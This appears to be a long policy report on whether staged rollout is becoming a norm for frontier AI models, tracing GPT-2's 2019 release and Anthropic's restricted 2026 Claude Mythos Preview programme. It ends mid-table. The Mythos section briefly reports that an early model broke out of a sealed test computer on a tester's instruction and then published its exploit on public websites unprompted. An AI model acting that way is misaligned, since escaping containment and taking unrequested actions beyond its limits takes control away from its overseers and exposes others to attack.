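# Whether staged rollout will become standard practice for frontier AI models

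## What staged rollout is and when a practice counts as a norm

In a staged rollout, a developer releases a new AI model first to a limited group of users and then to wider groups in steps, each of which it can delay or stop. The first step is a limited preview, in which only chosen organisations can use the model, and the last is general availability, when any ordinary customer can use it. The practice matters most for frontier developers, the companies whose best models are among the most capable available at the time. In 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, only to selected organisations, and OpenAI began the release of its GPT-5.6 models with a limited preview at the US government's request.

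In *Staged release*, Zach Stein-Perlman, an analyst of AI companies' safety practices, complained that the term had become vaguer over the years. It once meant publishing a weaker version of a model before the full one. For models that users reach only through a company's servers, he thought it had no precise definition beyond releasing the model narrowly at first and using that period to notice and fix problems.

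### What a developer can vary

The most visible choice is who has access. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) gives outside auditors and expert red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) as typical early users. In the 2026 releases, the early users were more often trusted partners, which are organisations chosen by the developer, the government or both to use a model before it is generally available.

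A developer also decides which capabilities to switch on. Stein-Perlman mentions releasing a weaker version first, or holding back plugins and fine-tuning (further training of the model on a customer's own data). But the early group doesn't always get less than the public gets later. In the GPT-5.6 preview, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, approved organisations could also use versions with relaxed safeguards. Safeguards are the measures that stop a released model from helping with dangerous requests, such as refusal training, classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, and account monitoring.

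Rollouts also differ in how users reach the model. If it stays on the developer's servers, the developer can enforce its rules, watch for abuse and cut people off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises this arrangement, which the researcher Toby Shevlane named structured access. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can run and alter the model and nobody can withdraw access. Developers can still stage the steps before publication. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes offering hosted access first, studying the model, and publishing the weights only if the developer is confident that the risk is minimal. However, the weights can leak before then. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, recounts that Stability AI meant to host its image generator Stable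 Diffusion for a while before publishing the weights, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

Finally, a developer chooses how long each step lasts. Solaiman found no standard time frame, and thought that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes several weeks, months or sometimes years. OpenAI planned general availability for GPT-5.6 "in the coming weeks". A developer can also tie the next step to a condition instead of a date, which is a much stronger commitment because a date arrives even if no one has fixed the problems.

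### Four practices that resemble it

Tiered access is a lasting arrangement in which vetted users get capabilities that the developer blocks in the public version. For example, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a plan to give many more organisations Mythos-class capabilities for specific cyberdefence tasks through the company's Cyber Verification Program. Customers outside a tier have to qualify for access, rather than wait for a wider release as they would with a limited preview. The two can look the same from outside for months, and a preview that the developer never widens becomes tiered access without any announcement.

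Government testing before release is also separate from staged rollout, though the two have started to merge in the United States. Testing there is done by the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a centre in the US Commerce Department called CAISI until autumn 2026. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates models for risks such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that by May 2026 all five major US developers took part and the centre had completed more than 40 assessments. None of this obliges a developer to stage a release, and it can still give everyone access at once after testing.

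The merging comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It introduced the category of covered frontier models, which the government designates because of their cyber capabilities. Under the voluntary framework in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can choose those partners together with the government. The text also says that it should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. Critics still speak of de facto licensing, in which developers need government approval in practice to release a model, although no law requires it.

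Some launches are gradual only because the company is short of computing capacity. A developer might admit a tenth of its subscribers each day until it has enough servers running. This does not count as a staged rollout if only a shortage of chips, and nothing the developer discovers about the model's behaviour, could stop the next step.

Finally, a developer may delay the whole release. The developer then learns nothing from outside use, and outside defenders can't use the model. To people excluded from a limited preview, the preview may seem little different from a delay. *Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively argues that Anthropic should have released Claude Mythos soon after training it, partly because holding back powerful models concentrates power among those who have them. The essay makes an exception for anyone focused narrowly on human misuse over weeks to months. Developers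 usually defend limited previews by citing that same risk over that same period, so the disagreement is largely about how long previews last and which risks count.

### What the restricted period is for

One purpose of staged rollout is to find failures that the developer's own tests missed. Real users try things that testers don't think of, and when a small group uses a hosted model, the developer can update or shut down every copy with little disruption. If a flaw turns up, fewer people have had the chance to exploit it, which is the main argument in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*. OpenAI gave this sort of reason for the GPT-5.6 preview, promising to keep testing and coordinating with partners during it. That was a statement of intent. Showing that the mechanism works would take a specific failure that was found in the preview and fixed before general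 availability.

Staged rollout is meant to improve the model being released before most people get it. It is easy to confuse with what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the developer learns from the current system how to make the next one safe. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes that principle at length in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*.

A second purpose is to repair safeguards. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic announces Project Glasswing* reported that, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it planned to launch new safeguards with an upcoming Claude Opus model and refine them on that model, which did not carry the same level of risk. But some of this work doesn't need a preview. OpenAI spent several weeks attacking and hardening GPT-5.6's protections before any partner had access, so the safeguards a model has at general availability may not all come from the restricted period.

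The third is to give defenders a head start. This was the stated reason for Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shared Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every leading operating system and browser, and expected such capabilities to spread soon. If defenders can run the model first, they can repair software before attackers have an equally good tool. Restricting access for this purpose is useful only until a similarly capable model is widely available. Defenders also need time to fix the flaws they find, so a four-week head start does little for software whose owners take six months to install a patch.

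### When staging is worth the trouble

Stein-Perlman was sceptical of staged release for two reasons. First, few releases push the frontier forward by much, and small advances hardly need a gradual release. Second, he wrote that "staged release seems superfluous" if a developer is already good at drawing out a model's dangerous capabilities in risk assessments, leaving a safety margin in case those assessments fall short, making the model robust against attempts to trick it, and monitoring users' inputs and fine-tuning data for misuse. His impression was that no developer was doing all of this very well yet. Staging matters more where testing before release is poor and protection against misuse is weak.

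On this view, staging is a substitute for other precautions. If that is right, a rule that every release must be staged would be wasteful, and a sensible norm would cover only models that are meaningfully better at something dangerous than what is already available. A careful developer might stage less as its safeguards improve, so less staging doesn't necessarily mean less caution. The developers that most need to stage are those with the worst tests, but they will have trouble knowing that their tests are bad. Leaving the decision to each company would therefore tend to produce staging where it is least needed.

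Stein-Perlman made an explicit exception to this argument for the point at which fairly small advances could enable catastrophic misuse, and wrote that models had not yet shown the warning signs. That now looks out of date for cyber capabilities. Anthropic said Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and a source told Axios that the government had stepped in over GPT-5.6 because of its "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026).

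The case for holding back the public version to give defenders a head start also rests on safeguards being imperfect, which is roughly what Stein-Perlman claimed. The head start depends on the state of the world's software and not on how good one developer's tests are. But if safeguards worked perfectly, the developer could give the public a version that refuses to help attackers and give defenders the unrestricted version on the same day. That would be tiered access, with nobody waiting. Safeguards will probably be imperfect in this area for some time, because a request to find a hole in a program looks much the same whoever makes it.

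### What makes a practice a norm

In this report, a norm is a practice that most developers follow, expect of each other, and are criticised or penalised for breaking. The part about expectations comes from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society*, in which a social norm exists only if enough people meet four conditions. They know the rule and know that it applies to the situation (contingency). They believe that enough others follow it (empirical expectations). They believe that others think they ought to follow it, and may punish them if they don't (normative expectations). And they prefer to follow it given those beliefs, but would stop if the beliefs turned out false (conditional preference). Nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, but this isn't a norm in Bicchieri's sense because they would do it whatever their neighbours did.

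Bicchieri argues that social norms are needed where self-interest conflicts with a result that everyone would prefer, and that they work by turning this conflict into a coordination problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers each gain 3 if both stage their releases and 1 if neither does. If only one stages, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. Each developer then does better by not staging, whatever the other does (4 beats 3, and 1 beats 0), so both end up with 1. Now suppose that a developer that doesn't stage while its rival does loses 2 in reputation or contracts. Its payoff falls from 4 to 2, so it does better to stage, for 3, if its rival stages. If its rival doesn't stage, it still does better not to. Both staging and neither staging are therefore stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each developer expects the other to do. Whether real payoffs resemble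 these is an empirical question. If staging is a developer's best choice whatever its rivals do, no norm is needed to sustain it.

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, by the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), gives the standard account of how norms begin and spread. Committed advocates, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, first persuade a few important actors. If a critical mass adopts the norm, a cascade follows in which others join through imitation and pressure to conform. Women's suffrage, for example, took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, and some forty-eight more adopted it in the next twenty years. In the final stage, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it, though many norms never get that far. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a cascade rarely starts before a third of states have adopted the norm. That threshold doesn't carry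 over well to an industry with perhaps half a dozen frontier developers, where a third is two companies. Their idea of a critical actor, one without which the norm can't achieve its purpose, carries over better, because one developer that releases a comparable model to everybody can end the head start that the others' staged rollouts give defenders.

Staged rollout already has advocates. *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard*, a forum post, calls for a release process modelled on Anthropic's programme. But Finnemore and Sikkink also suggest detecting a norm by looking at who feels obliged to explain themselves. The United States gave reasons for keeping land mines in Korea, which it would not have needed to do without an emerging norm against them. In June 2026 OpenAI felt it had to justify restricting GPT-5.6. It said it believed in broad access and, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6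 model under restrictions* (2026) reported, that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI objected more to the government's role than to staging itself, but its response still suggests that wide release was the norm at the time.

### Three tests

These accounts yield three questions to put to the 2026 record.

One test of whether staged rollout is a norm is whether most frontier developers do it. Developers can't form Bicchieri's empirical expectations about a practice that few of them visibly follow. Only releases that bring a real jump in a dangerous capability should count. If Stein-Perlman is right, releasing a minor update to everyone at once doesn't breach the norm. It also matters which developers don't stage their releases, since a single one with a comparable model can undo what the rest achieve.

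One test of a norm is whether developers face consequences for breaking it. The evidence would be public criticism, lost customers, official displeasure, or a developer rushing to explain why it didn't stage its rollout. Legal penalties are consequences too, but Bicchieri rightly separates legal rules from social norms, because a practice that only the law sustains is likely to end if the law is repealed.

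One test of whether staged rollout is a norm is whether developers continue it when no authority has asked them to stage that particular release. A preview that a government requests is evidence of the government's influence, but it is weak evidence of what the developer would have done otherwise. Rivals, customers and critics may still expect developers to stage releases, and on Bicchieri's account a norm exists only if they do. By this standard, the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, which was Anthropic's own decision, is stronger evidence of a norm than the GPT-5.6 preview. A developer that staged its next comparable model unprompted would provide stronger evidence than either.

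## GPT-2 and other early staged releases, 2019 to 2023

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with a page or so of plausible text. OpenAI published a version with about 8% of the full model's parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. AI researchers at the time normally put their trained models online. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), cited the risk that people would use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. A few news outlets got limited access to a demo, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*.

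In its February announcement, OpenAI called its decision an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong, and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months, but didn't set out a series of steps. It introduced the term "staged release" only in a May update, which MIT Technology Review described as a change of stance. So OpenAI seems to have worked out at least part of the plan as it went along.

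| 2019 | Parameters in the largest public version | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | OpenAI wanted researchers to have something to experiment with while the field discussed the risks of the full model |
| May | 355 million | OpenAI thought the misuse risk substantially lower than the full model's, and thought many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | OpenAI presented this as the next step after research with partners, and planned to publish the full model in a few months unless their findings or actual misuse changed its mind |
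| November | 1.5 billion | OpenAI found the full model only slightly more convincing than the August version, had no strong evidence of misuse, and wanted to help people detect its output |

(OpenAI first gave the two smaller sizes as 117 and 345 million, and later corrected the count.)

In May OpenAI also listed the factors it had weighed, including how easily people could get coherent text out of each model size, how soon others would replicate the model, what misuse it had seen, and how much demand there was for good uses. It gave no thresholds for these factors, so nobody outside the company could have predicted when the next version would come out.

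### What OpenAI learned while it waited

From May, OpenAI shared the larger versions with selected partners in AI and security research. By August it had four research partners. Cornell University studied whether GPT-2's text fooled people, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at use by extremists, the University of Oregon tested for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could detect GPT-2's output after the model was trained further. OpenAI published their early results in a technical report that it updated in November.

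Cornell researchers found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out the better samples, as a propagandist would, so the study tested the model together with a human editor. When OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, it wrote in the announcement that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

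In November OpenAI reported credibility scores out of 10 for three sizes: 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. It said the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model. This argument is reasonable for the last step but weak for the whole sequence, because if each step is small enough, the increase over what is already public will always look minor. A developer could reach a dangerous model without ever taking a step that seemed dangerous.

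Detection went less well. OpenAI's classifier caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI said was not accurate enough to use alone. In August it had estimated that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. To see why, suppose that 1% of a million posts are synthetic and the detector gets 5% of both kinds wrong (invented numbers, apart from the 95%). It would catch 9,500 synthetic posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones, so humans would have written about five in six of the flagged posts. OpenAI published the detector, although it acknowledged that this would help adversaries evade it.

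The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further to write propaganda for white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist positions, which showed that extremists could do the same. OpenAI found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no documented cases, and it conceded that it couldn't be aware of every threat. Only the smaller versions were public during this period, so the lack of documented misuse can't show whether the delay prevented harm or there was little harm to prevent.

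The nine months clearly produced research and a mediocre detector. The partners didn't find a flaw that OpenAI then fixed before the full release. Such a fix would have been hard to make permanent anyway, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it.

### The replications

OpenAI had said from the start that some researchers could reproduce its work. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that doing so would cost about $50,000 for a month on 80 rented GPUs (the chips used for training), or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He expected the delay to last at least a couple of months.

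Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, trained a model of the same size that spring. A Google research programme gave him computing power, and he spent €600–800 of his own money. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he promised to publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. After people argued with him, he decided not to publish it. With OpenAI's help, he also found that his model was much worse than the original. His follow-up, *Addendum*, reports a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 43.79 on one standard test, compared with 18.67 for GPT-2. He still withheld the model, partly because someone might use it as a shortcut to a stronger one and partly because publishing it would undercut his own argument for restraint.

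In August, when OpenAI had released GPT-2 only up to the 774-million-parameter version, two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, and their colleagues published the weights of a full-size replica. *OpenGPT-2* reports that the replica scored close to the original on most tests. The students had no previous experience in language modelling, and Google provided the computing, which they valued at about $50,000. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model whose developers had withheld the largest version. They argued for publishing because many others could do the same and because such models were the best available tool for detecting synthetic text.

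In November 2019, OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August. It said it had kept to its schedule for GPT-2 to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. The last months of the delay therefore protected very little and served mostly as a demonstration.

But groups had held back for longer than the cost of replicating GPT-2 would suggest. By August OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had replicated the model, and no one had published a full-size version. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, and the Grover team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had also adopted staged releases. The startup AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, noting that this matched what was already public. The arrangement failed because it needed the cooperation of everyone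 who could replicate the model, including any student who could get enough free computing from a cloud provider.

### The criticism

Howard reported at the time that most of the academic reaction was hostile. Researchers complained that GPT-2 was just a bigger version of an earlier model, and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to generate media hype. Nolan recalls accusations of a publicity stunt and an open letter from one AI publication urging OpenAI to release the model.

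Howard thought the first complaint missed the point, because showing that something can be done is often the most important step towards other people doing it. He also saw value in the delay. In computer security, someone who finds a flaw is expected to give others time to prepare before publishing the details, and he didn't want AI to have a weaker rule. But he worried that the delay shut out small research groups that might build defences, because they couldn't afford to spend $100,000 on their own model as easily as a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could. In the end, he was unsure whether OpenAI should publish.

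In response to the replication problem, OpenAI claimed only that withholding the model would limit which organisations could initially publish an equivalent and give the field more time for discussion. That claim held up fairly well. It doesn't address Howard's point about defenders, though the partnerships addressed it for a handful of universities.

OpenAI later became less sure that its caution had been worthwhile. In a 2025 post on safety, it said its approach to GPT-2 came from a period when it treated systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Miles Brundage, who had helped to plan the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, called this a rewriting of history. He wrote on X that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that many security experts had thanked it. In an essay quoted by Willison (2024) in *GPT-2 five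 years later*, Jack Clark, another of the original authors, compared the problem to financial trading, where a person can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right.

### From publishing weights to hosting models

OpenAI stopped publishing its main models' weights with the release of GPT-3 in June 2020. Customers used the model through an API, and new ones had to join a waiting list until November 2021. This removed the biggest weakness of the GPT-2 release, in which no step could be reversed. The API was a form of structured access. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argued that the developer must also prevent users from getting around its restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering the system.

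But a waiting list is weaker evidence of caution than a withheld model. GPT-3 was a commercial product, and a company may admit customers slowly because it is short of servers or support staff. Hosting also gave the developer more power over anyone studying the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, since auditors picked by the developer might fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

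OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it in March 2023. In between, it worked on safeguards and had more than 50 outside experts attack the model. Most of the precautions came before release. Paying ChatGPT subscribers could use GPT-4 on launch day, although software developers again had to join a waiting list. Clark, by then at Anthropic, doubted that the testing had found the model's limits. In a comment that Willison preserved, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners had any idea of the true extent of what GPT-4 could do.

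Meta tried a different compromise in February 2023 with LLaMA, a family of language models. It sent the weights to researchers whose applications it approved, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Stable Diffusion's weights had leaked in much the same way the year before. Vetting recipients did little to limit access because a single leaked copy could supply everyone. Meta's next generation, Llama 2, was an open-weight release from the start.

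By then researchers treated staged release as one option among several, no longer as the obvious cautious choice. Solaiman placed release methods on a six-step gradient: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open. She noted that GPT-2's staged release had caused debate but that some still recommended staging.

### Why no norm formed

For about six months in 2019, staged release began to look like a norm. OpenAI was openly trying to start one, and worked with the Partnership on AI, an industry and research group, on publication rules. Several developers copied OpenAI's approach. Even people who considered departing from it felt they had to explain themselves. Leahy invited objections before he published, and the Brown students defended their decision at the top of their report.

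Staged release didn't last by the first test, which is whether most frontier developers do it. Other developers copied it mostly for one type of model and around one year. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the general public as soon as it launched in November 2022.

The second test is whether developers suffer for breaking the practice, but most of the pressure in these cases was against withholding models. *The artefacts of intelligence*, Shevlane's dissertation on GPT-2 and similar cases, explains that openness was the established norm in AI research. OpenAI was therefore criticized for withholding its model. Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) celebrated the dataset the Brown students built for their replication, which was still getting close to 500,000 downloads a month that year. Leahy is the best counterexample, since argument alone persuaded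 him to hold back.

The GPT-2 release does best on the third test, because no authority asked OpenAI to stage it. But voluntary restraint was also easy to abandon. In May 2019 OpenAI said that other groups' growing ability to replicate the model had influenced what it published. Bicchieri's account would predict this, since a developer that holds back only while others do will stop when it expects them to publish.

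Strong evidence of harm might have changed those expectations. The partners could show that GPT-2 could produce propaganda, but without a documented victim or campaign, critics could reasonably call the danger speculative. The government also showed little interest. OpenAI testified in Congress about synthetic media in June 2019 and had urged governments to monitor AI's capabilities and effects, but the United States had no agency like CAISI to test GPT-2 or press a rival to wait.

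The third missing condition was a small number of capable rivals. Replicating GPT-2 cost $50,000, so an agreement among leading developers could not have protected the delay, because too many other people could end it. By the time of GPT-4, training cost so much that only a few companies could compete, which made coordination easier in principle. But there was still no documented serious harm or government request to give them a reason to coordinate.

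## Claude Mythos Preview and Anthropic's restricted releases

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, called it the first model since GPT-2 that a developer had initially kept from the public altogether. He thought the fear was much more specific than it had been with GPT-2, because releasing Mythos Preview would give any attacker with a credit card ways into nearly all the world's software.

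Some of the news had already leaked. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that a draft blog post got out through a misconfigured content management system. In the draft, Anthropic warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit software flaws far faster than defenders could respond.

### Why Anthropic held it back

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, after a 24-hour review to check that it wouldn't damage the company's own systems. It was the first time Anthropic had required such a review. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that later testing showed the model could find flaws and write exploits (working attacks that use those flaws) without human help. Anthropic decided to give the model to a small number of partners for defence, because the same skills would help attackers if anyone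 could buy access to it.

One example in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) is a flaw that had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to that machine. Another example is a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the problem.

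Anthropic itself decided to restrict the model, although it had been discussing the model's cyber capabilities with US officials. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Under that policy, Anthropic assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated AI research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. The policy therefore wouldn't necessarily require Anthropic to restrict a similar model.

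The system card also reports that a tester told an early version to break out of a sealed test computer. The model did so, then posted details of its exploit on several public websites without being asked. Anthropic didn't give this as the reason for restricting the model, and all the severe incidents it saw involved earlier versions.

### Who got access

Project Glasswing began with 11 outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, plus more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes). It also donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

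Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic used classifiers to monitor for misuse, such as building computer worms, but didn't block anything, since a defender may have good reasons to write an exploit. It therefore relied on vetting, contracts and monitoring for protection.

Anthropic set conditions for widening access but gave no dates. New partners had to meet its security requirements, and a general release had to wait for better safeguards. Anthropic published no measurable standard for those safeguards, so only it could judge when they were good enough.

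On 2 June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access to the model. They were in more than 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. It declined to name the new organisations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

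Those left out mostly responded by asking for access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for it. The choice of countries was also political. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* relays a *Financial Times* report that the expansion covered countries friendly to the United States, including France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access.

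Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if the number were only 100,000, the expanded programme would have reached 0.2% of them.

Anthropic's May and June progress reports don't mention whether anyone used the model without permission. About 200 organisations had access, and each presumably gave it to several employees, so the risk wasn't trivial. But the model stayed on hosted services, so Anthropic could cut off a stolen account.

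### How capable it was

The best outside evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A model has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, which the institute estimates would take people 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit.

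In May the institute tested a newer version, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulation modelled on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed it. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Glasswing partners had access to the stronger version from 7 April, so the April result understated the capability of the model they were using.

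These networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no active defenders and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The institute also gave the model access to the networks and told it to attack them. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

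OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in the May results, in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the gap between its three successes and Mythos Preview's six could easily be luck. Luck is a less likely explanation given Epoch AI's broader comparison, which combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks that mostly measure how well models write exploits. It found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead.

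Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on finding them had also jumped, so older models might have found many of them with the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the AI tools the maintainers had used before.

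### What the partners found and fixed

*Project Glasswing* (2026), in its update of 22 May, reported that Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical after about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Claude Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

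Outsiders could check very little of this at the time, because Anthropic kept the details of unpatched flaws private. The security company VulnCheck searched public records in the programme's early days and found 40 flaws credited to Anthropic's researchers, only one of them explicitly tied to Glasswing. That low count doesn't disprove the larger total, since the usual convention allows 90 days before disclosure.

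Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, it had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers by 22 May, and they had patched 97 (about 6%). On 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) showed 5,087 reported and 629 patched (about 12%). The share patched had roughly doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch had roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

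The comparison is rough because the dashboard includes flaws found by other Claude models, and many reports went to maintainers without an independent check. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that the company lowered some November totals after finding many duplicate reports. Anthropic may also miss patches that maintainers release quietly.

Fixing the flaws was the bottleneck. Several maintainers said they were short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports so they had more time to write patches. Companies that fix their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product patched over 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model. Those flaws may have been less serious, but the comparison suggests that access to the best model often mattered less than having staff to fix what it found.

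The head start probably most helped large software companies with their own security teams. Volunteer maintainers got a longer list of problems to fix, and a few more weeks of restriction wouldn't have given them enough time to finish it.

### The public version

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but it sent certain kinds of query to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* lists the topics as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on this model's outputs. Claude Mythos 5, which had the cyber safeguards lifted, went first to Glasswing partners.

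In early use, at least 95% of sessions never triggered the switch to Opus 4.8, according to SecurityWeek. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats all of them. The safeguards burdened security workers without special access. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was deliberately conservative and that Fable 5 might block some legitimate security work.

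On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had the highly robust safeguards that a general release would need. It released Fable 5 a week later. Outside testing was presumably well under way when Anthropic made that statement, so the statement looks too pessimistic. Part of the explanation may be that Anthropic accepted less precise safeguards for Fable 5, having earlier called it a major challenge to make safeguards both strong and precise.

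The preview visibly improved other people's software, but it isn't clear how much it contributed to these safeguards. Anthropic had planned to refine them on a public Opus model, and its Glasswing partners used the preview without having their requests blocked. Monitoring the partners may have helped, but Anthropic's progress reports don't describe any weakness in the safeguards that partners found and Anthropic fixed before June.

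### Other explanations for the restriction

The terms of the preview fit a safety motive well. Anthropic chose partners by how much damage an attack on their software could do and limited them to security work. The first public version left out the capability that Anthropic had said was dangerous. Three less flattering explanations for the restrictions are still worth checking.

Anthropic might have lacked the computing capacity for a public launch. The high price is consistent with a model that was expensive to run, and nine weeks could have been enough time to add servers. But a company that was only short of capacity could have used a waiting list or a higher price, without restricting what customers did with the model. It also wouldn't have been keen to give away $100 million of usage, which is 800 billion output tokens at the listed price. Fifty partners still use far less than the general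 public would, so a shortage could have reduced the revenue Anthropic gave up by restricting access, even if it wasn't the reason for the restriction.

Publicity is harder to dismiss as a motive. A model too dangerous to sell attracts attention, and teiss reported that by June Anthropic was worth $965 billion and racing OpenAI to go public. The AI Security Institute's tests and Epoch AI's comparison rule out the possibility that Anthropic invented the danger, but they can't show that it would have described the danger the same way with no investors watching. However, teiss expected the commercial benefit to come from offering the model more widely, and in the meantime Anthropic was giving up sales.

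Finally, Anthropic may have wanted to stop rivals from copying the model through distillation. Limiting Mythos Preview to vetted partners would have made copying harder. Anthropic clearly worried about distillation, which was one of the topics that Fable 5 diverted, and it may have wanted such protections in place before a public launch. But this doesn't explain why partners could use the model only for security, or why Anthropic put so much effort into repairing open-source code.

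In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it withheld the model "largely" because of its cyber capabilities, which leaves room for other motives. From the evidence, I think safety was the main reason and other considerations made it easier to withhold the model.

### From staging to tiered access

Anthropic never made Mythos Preview itself generally available. With the models that followed, it gave the public and vetted users different versions at about the same time, rather than repeating the nine-week wait.

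| 2026 | What the public could use | What vetted users could use |
|---|---|---|
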